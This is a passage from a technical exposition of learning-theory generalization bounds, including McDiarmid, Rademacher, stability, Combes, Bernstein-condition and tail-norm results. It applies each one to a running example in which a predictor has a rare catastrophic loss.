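The developers can also divide δ unevenly, as long as they choose the shares before seeing the sample. The bound for a predictor with share π of δ then contains ln(1/(πδ)) instead of ln(M/δ). Seldin applies this to binary decision trees, counting 2^(2^d) trees of depth d and giving deeper trees smaller shares. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the width is 0.024 × B for a tree of depth 3 and 0.19 × B for one of depth 10.

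Counting predictors does not give a useful bound for a large neural network. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, and the formula gives a width of about 33 × B, which is vacuous in the strict sense. However, many of those settings behave almost identically, so a better method would not count each one separately.

### McDiarmid's inequality and the largest gap

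The alternative is to study one number, the largest gap between risk and sample average over the whole hypothesis class. If this number is small, the gap is small for every predictor, including the chosen one. The largest gap isn't an average of independent losses, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. Colin McDiarmid published a more general inequality in 1989, which Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid's Inequality*, states as follows. Let f be a function of n independent cases, and suppose that replacing the i-th case never changes f by more than cᵢ. Then for any ε > 0,

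P(f − E[f] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

The proof reveals the cases one at a time and tracks the expected value of f given those revealed so far. Each new case shifts that expected value by an amount that averages zero and lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ. Hoeffding's lemma limits the effect of each shift, and the rest follows the proof of Hoeffding's inequality.

To apply this to the largest gap, we need to know how much one case can change it. Replacing a case leaves every predictor's risk unchanged and moves its sample average by at most B/n, so no gap, including the largest, can change by more than that. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of this step. It assumes values between −b and b and gets 2b/n, which is the same limit with B = 2b.

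The squares of n terms of size B/n add up to B²/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class therefore satisfies

risk ≤ sample average + E[largest gap] + B × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The last term equals Hoeffding's width for a single fixed predictor. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) derives the same term for functions between a and b, with b − a in place of B. In the running example, this term alone is 12,239, before anything is added to account for training the predictor on the same data.

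### Rademacher complexity

The expected largest gap measures how well the class can fit accidents of the sample. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) bounds it by a method called symmetrization. We imagine a second sample of n cases and replace each predictor's risk with its average loss on that sample, which can only raise the expected largest gap. Each case in one sample now has a partner in the other, and swapping partners at random doesn't change any probabilities. A swap reverses the sign of the difference between their losses, so we can multiply each difference by a random sign σᵢ, equally likely to be +1 or −1. Separating the two samples leaves two identical terms, and the expected largest gap is at most 2R, where

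R = E[largest value over the class of (σ₁ × loss₁ + … + σₙ × lossₙ)/n].

R is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. It is high if, for most random patterns of signs, some predictor has high losses where the sign is positive and low losses where it is negative.

Multiplying every loss by 100 multiplies R by 100, so this term scales with B too. Seldin's birthday class is an extreme case because it contains every rule for predicting whether a student's birthday is odd or even. If an error has loss B and no student appears twice in the sample, then for any assignment of signs, some rule is wrong on exactly the students whose sign is positive. R is therefore B/2, and adding 2R, which equals B, makes the bound vacuous in the strict sense.

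Rare catastrophes can have a much smaller effect on R. A case is dangerous if at least one predictor in the class would cause a catastrophe on it. If a share P of all cases is dangerous, catastrophes add at most P × B to 2R, because they can occur only on dangerous cases. If P is one in a million, they add at most 1. But P depends on every predictor the algorithm could have chosen. If a class of fire alarms includes one that never rings, every fire is a dangerous case, even if the chosen alarm is excellent.

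The developers don't know P, so they might estimate R from the sample by averaging over random signs while keeping the observed losses. *Mathematics of Data Science* describes the resulting bound as slightly looser. The estimate can be off by a multiple of B/√n, and the usual form of the bound replaces the last term with 3B × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 40,743 in the running example. If none of the sampled cases is dangerous, the estimated 2R is at most 1, so nearly all of the bound comes from this last term, which allows for cases that the sample didn't contain.

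### Algorithmic stability

A bound that covers a whole class of predictors ignores how the algorithm chooses among them. In 2002, Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff instead based bounds on a property of the algorithm called uniform stability. A learning algorithm is γ-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any possible test case by at most γ. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a version based on removing an example, which also covers randomized algorithms, and notes that neither the form nor the number of possible predictors matters.

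Stability limits the expected gap directly. Replacing one training example with a new case and retraining changes the predictor's loss on that case by at most γ. Only the retrained predictor has trained on that case, so the risk exceeds the sample average by at most γ in expectation.

McDiarmid's inequality handles the deviation from that expectation. Replacing one example changes the risk by at most γ and the sample average by at most γ + B/n, so the gap changes by at most 2γ + B/n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

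risk ≤ sample average + γ + (2nγ + B) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

*Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2002) restates Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem with slightly looser constants. If γ is zero, the algorithm ignores its data and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's bound. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that γ shrinks like 1/n for some regularized methods, which penalize complicated predictors. Both parts of the width then shrink like 1/√n.

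A catastrophic loss makes uniform stability very hard to achieve. Kutin and Niyogi point out that an algorithm whose predictors output only yes or no cannot be uniformly stable with γ below the loss from an error unless it always returns the same predictor. The same reasoning applies to catastrophes. Suppose that some test case ends in catastrophe after training on one dataset but not after training on another. We can turn the first dataset into the second by replacing one example at a time, and at some step the loss on that case must fall from 1,000,000 to at most 1. So γ is at least 999,999 unless the training data don't affect which cases end in catastrophe.

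Randomness in the algorithm can make the jump smaller, because γ then limits the change in the expected loss on each case. If one example changes the probability of a catastrophe on any given case by at most 1 in 10,000, γ is about 100. The width is then about 36,800, three times Hoeffding's.

### The 2026 results on stability

The weakness of Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound is that it multiplies γ by √n. If γ is proportional to 1/√n, the bound doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák reduced this term in 2018 and 2019, and Bousquet, Yegor Klochkov and Nikita Zhivotovskiy improved it again in 2020, but a factor of ln n remained. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed that factor in August 2026. Up to a constant, the gap is now at most

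γ × ln(1/δ) + B × √(ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. None of these improvements changed how the second term depends on B.

For the running example, the older bound from Bousquet and Elisseeff's method is still better. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove that for every r ≥ 2, the r-th root of E[|gap|ʳ] is at most 33rγ + B√(2r/n). Applying Markov's inequality with r = ln(1/δ) gives a width of about 66,500 + 269γ, compared with 12,239 + 246γ for the older bound. At this sample size, no other choice of r makes the new bound lower than the older one for any γ. The new bound can be lower once n exceeds about 12,000, but only if γ is large enough to outweigh the larger constant on B.

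The form of the bound cannot be improved, though its constants might be. Earlier lower bounds left this open because they either used functions whose range grows with n or held only at a constant confidence level. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructed an actual γ-stable learner with losses between 0 and B whose gap matches the upper bound's order. For all but very small n, a single learner does this at every confidence level from δ = 1/e down to a value exponentially small in n.

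The learner predicts a number, the correct answer is always 0, and the loss equals the prediction. Each case has a very large number of random signs. Occasionally, one is positive in at least five eighths of the training cases. The learner then adjusts its predictions to that sign, which lowers the average training loss. In new cases the sign is positive only half the time, so the risk stays at B/2. The adjustment grows gradually with the imbalance, which keeps the learner stable. A separate random sign, which training doesn't affect, moves every loss up or down by B/4 and produces the term containing B.

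This learner is artificial, with a number of signs that grows exponentially in n. Its losses also vary from case to case by a large part of B, unlike losses from rare catastrophes. The lower bound rules out a better general formula that uses only γ, B, n and δ, but Dewasurendra notes that knowing more about a particular algorithm, such as the curvature of its loss, may justify a tighter bound.

### Differences that are usually small

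McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on how much replacing any one case could change the statistic, however unlikely the replacement. Kontorovich (2013), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, points out that the resulting bound depends on the worst-case constant even when large changes occur only on a small set of exceptions. In the running example, replacing one ordinary case with another changes the sample average by at most 0.0001, but replacing it with a catastrophe changes the average by about 100.

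In 2002, Samuel Kutin proposed a version of McDiarmid's inequality with two limits. It applies when replacing one case changes the function by at most c, except with a small probability, and never by more than a larger number b. If c is λ/n and the exceptional probability falls exponentially with n, it gives almost the same kind of guarantee as McDiarmid's, with λ in the exponent instead of b. However, b still determines how big n must be and which deviations the inequality covers.

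Kutin and Niyogi used this to analyse algorithms that are stable on most training sets but not all. That extended the theory to many more algorithms, but it did not remove the loss range. For large enough n and a limited range of τ, their main theorem states that

P(|gap| > τ) ≤ 4 exp(−τ²n / (1440(λ + B)²)).

In the running example, this would give a width of about 794,000 even with λ = 0, assuming 10,000 cases were enough for the theorem to apply. The catastrophe rate also doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition, because it doesn't fall as the developers collect more data. Kontorovich avoids a fixed limit on the changes by assuming light tails, which make very large changes extremely rare.

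### Combes's theorem

Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, drops the larger limit b completely. Let G be a set of "good" samples, let q be the probability that a sample is not in G, and give each position i a number cᵢ. The distance between two samples is the sum of cᵢ over the positions where they differ. The theorem assumes that for any two good samples, the values of f differ by at most this distance. Outside G, f can do anything. Write μ for the expected value of f given that the sample is good, and C for c₁ + … + cₙ. Then for ε ≥ qC,

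P(f − μ ≥ ε) ≤ q + exp(−2(ε − qC)² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)),

and the same limit applies to deviations below μ.

The assumption has to cover every pair of good samples, including those that differ in several positions. In a 2024 revision of the paper, Combes requires the limit only for pairs that differ in a single position and wrongly treats the two conditions as equivalent. If the only good samples of two coin tosses are "both heads" and "both tails", no two good samples differ in exactly one position. The weaker condition then places no restriction on f, and the proof fails.

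It might seem simpler to apply McDiarmid's inequality to the good samples alone. That usually doesn't work, because restricting attention to good samples can make independent cases dependent. Combes instead replaces f with a smoothed function that has bounded differences everywhere:

g(x) = the lowest value, over all good samples y, of f(y) + distance(x, y).

The proof then has four steps:

1. On good samples, g equals f. Choosing y = x shows that g(x) is at most f(x), and the assumption shows that no other good y gives a lower value.
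2. Replacing the i-th case changes g by at most cᵢ, because it changes every distance by at most cᵢ. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies to g.
3. The expected value of g is at most μ + qC. On a bad sample, g is at most the lowest good value of f plus C, which is at most μ + C, and bad samples have probability q.
4. Since f and g differ only on bad samples, replacing g with f adds at most q to the probability.

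By the theorem, f is usually close to μ, its average over good samples. Combes shows with a counterexample that f may not be close to its expected value. Let f be 2ⁿ if all n tosses of a fair coin are tails, and 0 otherwise. For n = 20, f is 1,048,576 with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so its expected value is 1. If the good samples are those where f is 0, then μ is 0, and f almost always equals μ.

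Earlier inequalities of this kind, including Kutin's and one Lutz Warnke published in 2015, become uninformative when b is very large. Combes calls this an artefact, since the theorem needs only the probability of a bad sample. That is correct for predicting where f will usually lie, but a bound on the risk concerns the true expected value, which depends on how large f is on bad samples.

In some problems the difference between the two averages is negligible, as in Combes's example of counting the triangles in a random network. With 1,000 nodes and a link between each pair with probability 0.1, adding one link could create up to 998 triangles, but on average it creates about 10. The probability that any link could create more than 60 is below one in a trillion. Since the network has at most about 166 million triangles, leaving out the cases where a link could create more than 60 changes the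 expected count by less than 0.001. A catastrophe rate of one in 10 million is too high to make the difference negligible when the loss is 1,000,000.

### What the theorem leaves out of the running example

Return to the system that the developers finished before testing, and suppose that its catastrophe rate p is 10⁻⁷. Let f be the average loss in 10,000 tests, and call a sample good if it contains no catastrophe. About 1 sample in 1,000 is bad. Within the good samples, each cᵢ is 1/10,000, so C is 1. The average μ is the mean of the ordinary losses. With δ = 0.05, Combes's theorem gives

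μ ≤ 0.1 + 0.0133 = 0.1133.

This bounds a different quantity from Hoeffding's 12,239, so the much smaller figure is not in itself an improvement. The risk also includes p × B, which is 0.1 here. Adding it brings the upper limit to about 0.21, the same figure that Hoeffding's inequality gave under this assumed rate. In this example, Combes's smoothing amounts to counting every catastrophe as an ordinary loss of 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the inequality.

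| Catastrophe rate, p | Samples with a catastrophe | Combes's bound on the mean ordinary loss | Omitted part, p × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.113 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | 0.123 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | none at δ = 0.05 | 10 |

When the catastrophe rate rises from one in 10 million to one in a million, the bound on the ordinary losses rises by less than 0.01, while the omitted part grows tenfold. If B were a billion instead of a million, the third column would stay the same and every figure in the last column would be a thousand times larger. The theorem also takes p as an input, but 10,000 clean tests can only show that p is below 0.0003.

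Combes gives a general bound on the difference between the true average and μ, which is 2q times the largest absolute value of f. For p = 10⁻⁷ this bound is about 2,000, although the actual difference is 0.1. The bound is loose because it allows f to be 1,000,000 on every bad sample, whereas one catastrophe in 10,000 tests raises the average by only about 100.

Other versions of the theorem don't supply the missing part either. *Quality control in sublinear time* (2025) uses the fact that μ is at most the true average divided by 1 − q when the function is never negative. This helps to show that f is rarely far above its true average, but to bound the risk, the developers need a limit on how far the true average can lie above μ. Wu and Zhang (2017), in *Distribution-dependent concentration inequalities for tighter generalization bounds*, point out that Combes's bound can be tightened, but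 their inequalities also use conditional averages.

For a predictor trained on the same cases, f would be the largest gap over the class, and a good sample would have to contain no dangerous cases. Such a sample could be much less likely than one in which the chosen predictor causes no catastrophe. The conditional average of the largest gap would still include p × B for every predictor in the class, because each gap contains the full risk while the good samples contain no catastrophes. Symmetrization could not remove this part, because it requires the sample and the new cases to have the same distribution.

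## When learning is faster than one over the square root of the sample size

The uniform bounds for a trained predictor shrink like 1/√n. The excess risk is the risk of the chosen predictor minus the risk of the best one in its class. Under some conditions it shrinks like 1/n, which learning theorists call a fast rate. Reducing the excess risk tenfold then requires ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much.

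Most of these results are for empirical risk minimization ("ordinary training" below), which chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss in the sample.

### The Bernstein condition

Let f be any predictor in the class and f* the best one. Write D for the loss of f minus the loss of f* on the same case. The expected value of D is the excess risk of f, written Δ. The Bernstein condition requires that for every f in the class,

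E[D²] ≤ K × Δ^β,

for some constant K and some exponent β between 0 and 1. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, also give a version with the variance of D in place of E[D²], which leads to the same rates.

When β is above zero, a predictor whose risk is almost as low as the best one's must also have almost the same losses, case by case. A sample is then unlikely to make a worse predictor look better. When β = 0, every class satisfies the condition with K = B², because D always lies between −B and B.

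For a class of M predictors, the rate follows from Bernstein's inequality. Ordinary training can choose f only if the average of D in the sample is zero or less, so that it falls short of its expected value by at least Δ. Since D differs from its expected value by at most 2B, the probability of this is at most

exp(−nΔ² / (2KΔ^β + 4BΔ/3)).

Write L for ln(M/δ). Any predictor for which nΔ²/(2KΔ^β + 4BΔ/3) is at least L has a probability of at most δ/M of looking as good as f*. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, ordinary training chooses none of these predictors. The chosen one therefore satisfies

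nΔ² ≤ L × (2KΔ^β + 4BΔ/3).

One of the two terms in the brackets makes up at least half of their sum, so Δ is at most the larger of

(4KL/n)^(1/(2−β)) and 8BL/(3n).

The first of these shrinks like n^(−1/(2−β)), which is 1/√n for β = 0, n^(−2/3) for β = ½, and 1/n for β = 1.

### Clear margins and perfect predictors

The Bernstein condition generalizes a margin condition that Alexandre Tsybakov published for classification in 2004. For example, suppose a forecaster must predict "rain" or "no rain" and has a loss of 1 for each error. If the chance of rain is 70 per cent, the expected loss is 0.3 for predicting rain and 0.7 for predicting no rain. The margin on that day is the difference, 0.4.

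Suppose the chance of rain is never between 40 and 60 per cent, so the margin is always at least 0.2. A predictor that disagrees with the best one on a share s of days has an excess risk Δ of at least 0.2 × s. Since D² is 1 on those days and 0 on all others, E[D²] equals s, which is at most 5Δ. The Bernstein condition therefore holds with β = 1 and K = 5.

Tsybakov's condition also allows small margins if they are rare. It requires the probability of a margin below t to be at most a constant times t^q. Days with a margin above t contribute at most Δ/t to s, and the other days contribute at most a constant times t^q. Choosing t to balance these two bounds gives β = q/(1 + q). Tsybakov assumed that the class contains the best of all possible classifiers, which the Bernstein condition does not require.

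A class that contains a perfect predictor, one whose loss is always zero, also has a fast rate. Then D is the loss of f, which lies between 0 and B, so D² ≤ B × D and the condition holds with β = 1 and K = B. Van Erven and colleagues trace this result to a 1974 book by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which gave a fast bound for this case and a slow one for classes without a perfect predictor.

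### Localization

Localization extends these rates to classes with infinitely many predictors. A uniform bound covers every predictor in the class, including bad ones that training is very unlikely to choose. We can use that bound to show that the chosen predictor's excess risk is at most some number r, and then discard every predictor whose excess risk is above r. The 2026 paper *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, for example, restricts a class of neural networks in this way and bounds the variance of the remaining loss differences by a constant times r. The smaller variance gives a tighter bound, and so a smaller r. If β = 1 and we ignore the range term, each round replaces r with √(r × 2KL/n), the geometric mean of r and 2KL/n, so repeated rounds bring r down towards 2KL/n, which is the fast rate. In an infinite class, the Rademacher complexity of the remaining predictors replaces L.

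### Fast rates when one outcome is catastrophic

Suppose that f differs from the best predictor only on a region of probability p, where its loss is higher by B. Then

Δ = pB and E[D²] = pB² = B × Δ.

The Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and K = B, however small p is. The bound shrinks at the fast rate of 1/n, but it is still proportional to B.

For a class of one million predictors and δ = 0.05, L is 16.8. The table shows four bounds for the running example, where B is 1,000,000.

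| Bound on the excess risk | With 10,000 cases | Cases needed for a bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, without the condition | 58,000 | 34 trillion |
| Van Erven and colleagues' theorem | 8,400 | 84 million |
| Bernstein's inequality, with β = 1 and K = B | 5,600 | 56 million |
| Zero-failure argument | 1,680 | 17 million |

The zero-failure argument applies because, in this example, f can match the best predictor's average only if the sample contains none of its catastrophes.

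Van Erven and colleagues' theorem uses the central condition, which requires E[exp(−ηD)] ≤ 1 for some positive η. When some predictors are terrible, this condition is easier to satisfy than the Bernstein condition, which can fail because those predictors make E[D²] large, even though training easily avoids them. In the catastrophe example, D is never negative, so the central condition holds for every η. The resulting bound is 5 × max(B, 1/η) × L/n, which still depends on B however large η is.

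The fast rate is also easily lost. Suppose the best predictor causes a catastrophe on 1 case in 10,000, and another predictor causes one slightly more often, on different cases. If the second predictor's excess risk is 1, E[D²] is about 201 million, which is 201 times B × Δ. Ruling out such predictors with Bernstein's inequality then takes about 6.8 billion cases instead of 56 million.

When losses have no maximum, we cannot set K = B. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove fast rates for such losses using a "witness condition". It requires that whenever a predictor is worse than the best one, a training example has a non-negligible chance of revealing this. The condition rules out predictors that have an extremely large loss with extremely small probability, which is the problem in the running example.

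Grünwald and Mehta illustrate the need for it with a fair coin. A predictor assigns a probability to heads, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If every toss in the sample is tails, ordinary training sets the probability of heads to zero, so the expected loss on the next toss is infinite. With ten tosses, this happens in about one sample in 1,000.

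Researchers still use Bernstein-type conditions. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) applies one to finding a single predictor that performs well on each of several groups of cases. The slow rate in that problem is one over the square root of the expected number of cases from the group. If a dangerous group makes up one case in a million, a sample of 10,000 contains an average of 0.01 cases from that group, so a faster rate does not help.

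### Penalizing variance during training

Ordinary training ignores how much a predictor's losses vary. Maurer and Pontil's sample-variance penalization instead chooses the predictor that minimizes

average loss + λ × √(V/n),

where V is the sample variance of its losses and λ is a number of at least zero. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training.

The method minimizes an empirical Bernstein bound that holds for the whole class. For M predictors and λ = √(2 ln(2M/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's risk is at most its objective plus 7B ln(2M/δ)/(3(n − 1)). The chosen predictor has the lowest objective, so its risk is at most the objective of f* plus this range term. If f* has the same loss on every case, its objective equals its risk, so the excess risk is at most the range term. For one million predictors in the running example, the range term is about 4,085.

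Maurer and Pontil's general theorem also covers many infinite classes and does not need a Bernstein condition. After rescaling to losses with range B, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ √(32σ² ln(3N/δ)/n) + 22B ln(3N/δ)/(n − 1).

Here σ² is the variance of the best predictor's loss. N measures the size of the class and is ten times the number of loss patterns needed to approximate every predictor's losses on any 2n cases to within B/n. In the theorem, λ is √(18 ln(3N/δ)). If σ is zero and N grows slowly with n, the excess risk shrinks almost like 1/n. But the constants are large. With one million predictors, the second term alone is about 44,500 in the running example.

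An example with two predictors shows how ordinary training can be slower. One predictor always has a loss of ½. The other has a loss of 0 or 1, with an expected value of ½ + ε. Ordinary training wrongly selects the second whenever its average loss in the sample falls below ½. With 10,000 cases and ε = 0.005, this error occurs in about 16 per cent of samples. Penalizing the variance with λ = 2.5 adds about 0.0125 to the second predictor's score, which reduces the error to about one sample in 4,000.

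Maurer and Pontil prove that, for small enough δ, ordinary training has an excess risk of at least √(ln(1/δ)/(8n)) with probability at least δ. The ε in this result shrinks as n grows, but for a fixed ε, a large enough sample makes the wrong choice very unlikely under either method.

They also ran an experiment with 500 predictors. Each predictor's loss was either a − b or a + b, with equal probability. For each predictor, they drew a at random between ¼ and ¾ and b between 0 and ¼. They then compared ordinary training with variance penalization at λ = 2.5 on samples of 10 to 500 cases, averaging over 10,000 randomly generated distributions. Penalizing variance gave consistently lower risk, but the gain was small compared with the best predictor's risk of about ¼. The experiment had no rare losses, so even a small sample usually included both of a predictor's loss values.

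According to Maurer and Pontil, the method does worse than ordinary training when better predictors have more variable losses, a situation they consider somewhat unnatural.

### A convex version

Variance penalization can be hard to compute. Many common losses are convex in a model's parameters, so an optimizer that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. The variance usually isn't convex, so adding it can create other low points where the optimizer gets stuck.

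Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, avoid this by minimizing a worst-case weighted average of the losses. The weights p₁, …, pₙ are nonnegative, add up to 1 and satisfy

½ × Σ(n × pᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ,

where ρ limits how far they can be from equal. For any fixed weights, the weighted average is convex if the loss is. The highest of several convex functions is also convex, so the worst case is too.

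The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the worst-case average is at most the ordinary average plus √(2ρV/n), where V is now computed by dividing by n. The two are equal when the least favourable weights, which increase linearly with the loss, are all nonnegative, as usually happens when the losses vary enough. Minimizing the worst-case average is then the same as minimizing the ordinary average plus this variance penalty.

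If one of 10,000 cases is a catastrophe and ρ = 3, the least favourable weighting multiplies that case's weight by about 3.4, which raises the average loss from about 100 to about 345. If the sample contains no catastrophe, every loss is at most 1, so no weighting can raise the average above 1.

Duchi and Namkoong's bound on the risk therefore needs a separate range term, 11Bρ/(3n). For one million predictors, their theorem requires ρ to be about 167, which makes this term about 61,400 in the running example, more than twice the uniform Hoeffding width of 28,990.

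Duchi and Namkoong also construct a problem in which ordinary training has an excess risk of at least 1/√n with probability at least about 9 per cent. Their method's excess risk is at most 45 ln(n)/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n, but this bound is below 1/√n only when n exceeds about 330,000. They call the example somewhat contrived, and its loss is defined relative to the best answer, which a real learner would not know.

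In a simulation with 50 parameters, the convex method had a lower average risk than ordinary training in every setting. In one setting with 100 cases, the average risk over 1,200 runs was 0.0076 with the convex method and 0.042 with ordinary training. The simulation favoured the convex method because the best parameters also had the lowest variance.

A test on real data used 6,590 amino-acid sequences, and the task was to predict which ones an HIV enzyme would cut. Over 50 random splits of the data, the convex method made fewer errors on the sequences that the enzyme cuts and only slightly more on the others. The cut sequences were the "rare" class, but they made up 21 per cent of the data, so every training set contained many of them.

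### When the best predictor is unsafe

A predictor can have a small excess risk and still be unsafe. If every predictor in a class causes a catastrophe on at least 1 case in 1,000, even the best one has a risk of at least 1,000. More training data can bring the chosen predictor's risk closer to the best one's, but getting below 1,000 requires a different class.

The developers also cannot calculate a fast-rate bound from the sample alone, because K and β depend on the unknown distribution and on which predictor is best. Assuming favourable values of K and β has the same weakness as assuming a catastrophe rate.

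Penalizing variance helps only with catastrophes that appear in the data. With λ = 2.5, one catastrophe in 10,000 cases adds a penalty of about 250, but a catastrophe missing from the sample adds none. Suppose a class contains one safe predictor and one million dangerous ones, each with a catastrophe rate of 1 in 1,000. On average, about 45 of the dangerous predictors cause no catastrophe in 10,000 cases. If one of these has an average loss of 0.10 on the sample, compared with 0.11 for the safe predictor, and their variances are similar, both training methods select the dangerous one over the safe one.

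About 16,800 cases would be enough to expose every one of these dangerous predictors with 95 per cent probability.

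## Replacing the range with a measure of the tail

Some losses can be arbitrarily large, such as the squared error of a forecast or the bill for an accident when no contract caps it. The range is then infinite, and so is Hoeffding's width. The usual remedy is to assume that the probability of a large loss falls quickly enough as its size grows, and to replace B with a number that measures how quickly. Such a number also exists for every loss with a maximum, but it helps little when B is huge because of a rare catastrophe.

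### Two norms and a variance proxy

The sub-Gaussian norm of a loss X is the smallest K for which

E[exp(X²/K²)] ≤ 2,

and the sub-exponential norm is the smallest K for which

E[exp(X/K)] ≤ 2.

Both norms limit how often large losses occur without requiring the loss to have a maximum. By Markov's inequality, a loss with a sub-exponential norm of K reaches t with probability at most 2exp(−t/K). A sub-Gaussian norm of K gives the bound 2exp(−t²/K²), which falls much faster as t grows, like the tail of a normal distribution.

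A third measure, the variance proxy, is more convenient for calculating a bound because it gives exact constants. The number s² is a variance proxy for X if, for every λ,

E[exp(λ(X − risk))] ≤ exp(s²λ²/2).

The smallest such s² is never below the variance, and for a normal distribution it equals the variance. Hoeffding's lemma amounts to the statement that B²/4 is a variance proxy for every loss with range B. The range enters Hoeffding's proof only through that lemma, so the other steps still work with s² and give

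P(sample average ≤ risk − ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2s²)),

width = s × √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

A loss with an exponential tail has no variance proxy, because E[exp(λX)] is infinite when λ is large. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *Convex Order Comparisons for Sub-Gamma Random Variables*, use a standard definition that requires the inequality only for λ between −1/α and 1/α. The result is a Bernstein-type bound:

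width = s × √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) + α × ln(1/δ)/n.

A loss with a finite sub-exponential norm satisfies this condition with s and α both at most a constant times the norm.

### The norm of a rare catastrophe

Suppose the loss is B with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then E[exp(X²/K²)] is 1 − p + p × exp(B²/K²). Setting this equal to 2 gives exp(B²/K²) = 1 + 1/p, and the same steps work for the other norm:

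sub-Gaussian norm = B/√(ln(1 + 1/p)),

sub-exponential norm = B/ln(1 + 1/p).

The catastrophe rate enters only through a logarithm. The table uses B = 1,000,000.

| Catastrophe rate, p | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Sub-exponential norm | Sub-Gaussian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 99,500 | 217,000 | 465,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 109,000 | 330,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 316 | 62,000 | 249,000 |
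| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00000001 | 0.1 | 31,000 | 176,000 |

Between the last two rows, the catastrophe becomes 10 million times rarer, but the sub-exponential norm only halves. *Sharp Concentration Inequalities* (Shen and Lv, 2026) uses a yes-or-no variable with a tiny probability as its basic example of a norm far above the standard deviation.

### The best variance proxy

The norms are usually stated with loose constants, so one might hope that the best possible variance proxy does better. Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul found it for yes-or-no variables in 1998, and *The Kearns–Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions* (2014) gives a direct proof. For a loss of 0 or B it is

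s² = B² × (1 − 2p) / (2 ln((1 − p)/p)).

With p = 10⁻⁷, s is about 176,000, whereas Hoeffding's lemma uses 500,000. The best proxy therefore narrows the width by a factor of about 2.8, from 12,239 to 4,311. The kl bound gave 300 from the same 10,000 clean tests without assuming any catastrophe rate.

The Kearns–Saul inequality can also be applied without assuming a rate. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) extends it to any loss with a known range by replacing p with the mean's position in that range. The extended inequality improves on Hoeffding's unless the mean is exactly in the middle of the range. In the running example, solving for the unknown mean gives an upper bound of about 7,800.

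The proxy is so large because it has to cover errors in both directions. For a loss of 0 or 1, *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) shows that the proxy equals the variance only when p is ½, and that the λ that determines the proxy is 2 ln((1 − p)/p). When p is below ½, this λ is positive, so the proxy is determined by samples with too many catastrophes, whereas an upper bound on the risk fails when a sample has too few.

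The variance itself is enough in that direction. In the proof of Hoeffding's lemma, r is the probability of a zero loss after reweighting. It starts at 1 − p and rises towards 1, so r(1 − r) never exceeds p(1 − p), which is the variance when B is 1. The width is then 316 × 0.0245, or 7.7, the same as Maurer's second-moment inequality gives.

### Combining a norm with the variance

Several recent inequalities put the variance, or something close to it, in the main term and use the norm only in a term that shrinks like 1/n. Four of the results below come from two papers. In one, Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif find the smallest s for each α when the loss is binary. In the other, *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, Maurer and Pontil (2021) define the sub-exponential norm as the smallest K for which the r-th root of E[|X|ʳ] is at most rK for every r ≥ 1. By that definition,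 the norm here is about 22,800 instead of 62,000.

The table gives the widths for 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05. Every row except the first assumes a catastrophe rate of at most 10⁻⁷.

| What replaces the range | Width |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Hoeffding) | 12,239 |
| Best variance proxy (Kearns–Saul) | 4,311 |
| Sub-exponential norm alone (Maurer and Pontil) | 2,166 |
| Fourth moment and sub-exponential norm (Maurer and Pontil) | 474 |
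| The same with the best choice of moment | 166 |
| Best pair of s and α (Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif) | 85 |

In the last row, s is about 1,250 and α is about 182,000. The large α loosens the bound only slightly because the formula divides it by n.

Kroshnin and Suvorikova (2025), in *Bernstein-type and Bennett-type inequalities for unbounded matrix martingales*, go further by using the norm of deviations in only one direction. Their upper bound on the risk uses the norm of the amount by which a loss falls below the risk. That amount is at most the risk, 0.1, so the norm term is close to zero and the width is again 7.7.

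Even 7.7 is a poor return on the assumed catastrophe rate, which already limits the catastrophic part of the risk to 0.1.

### Losses whose tail really is light

Tail measures work well when the probability of a large loss falls smoothly as the loss grows. For example, an exponentially distributed loss with a mean of 0.1 has an infinite range but a sub-exponential norm of only 0.2. The Bernstein-type bound holds with s = α = 0.1 and has a width of about 0.0025 for 10,000 test examples. Hoeffding's bound for losses between 0 and 1 has a width of 0.0122, nearly five times as large.

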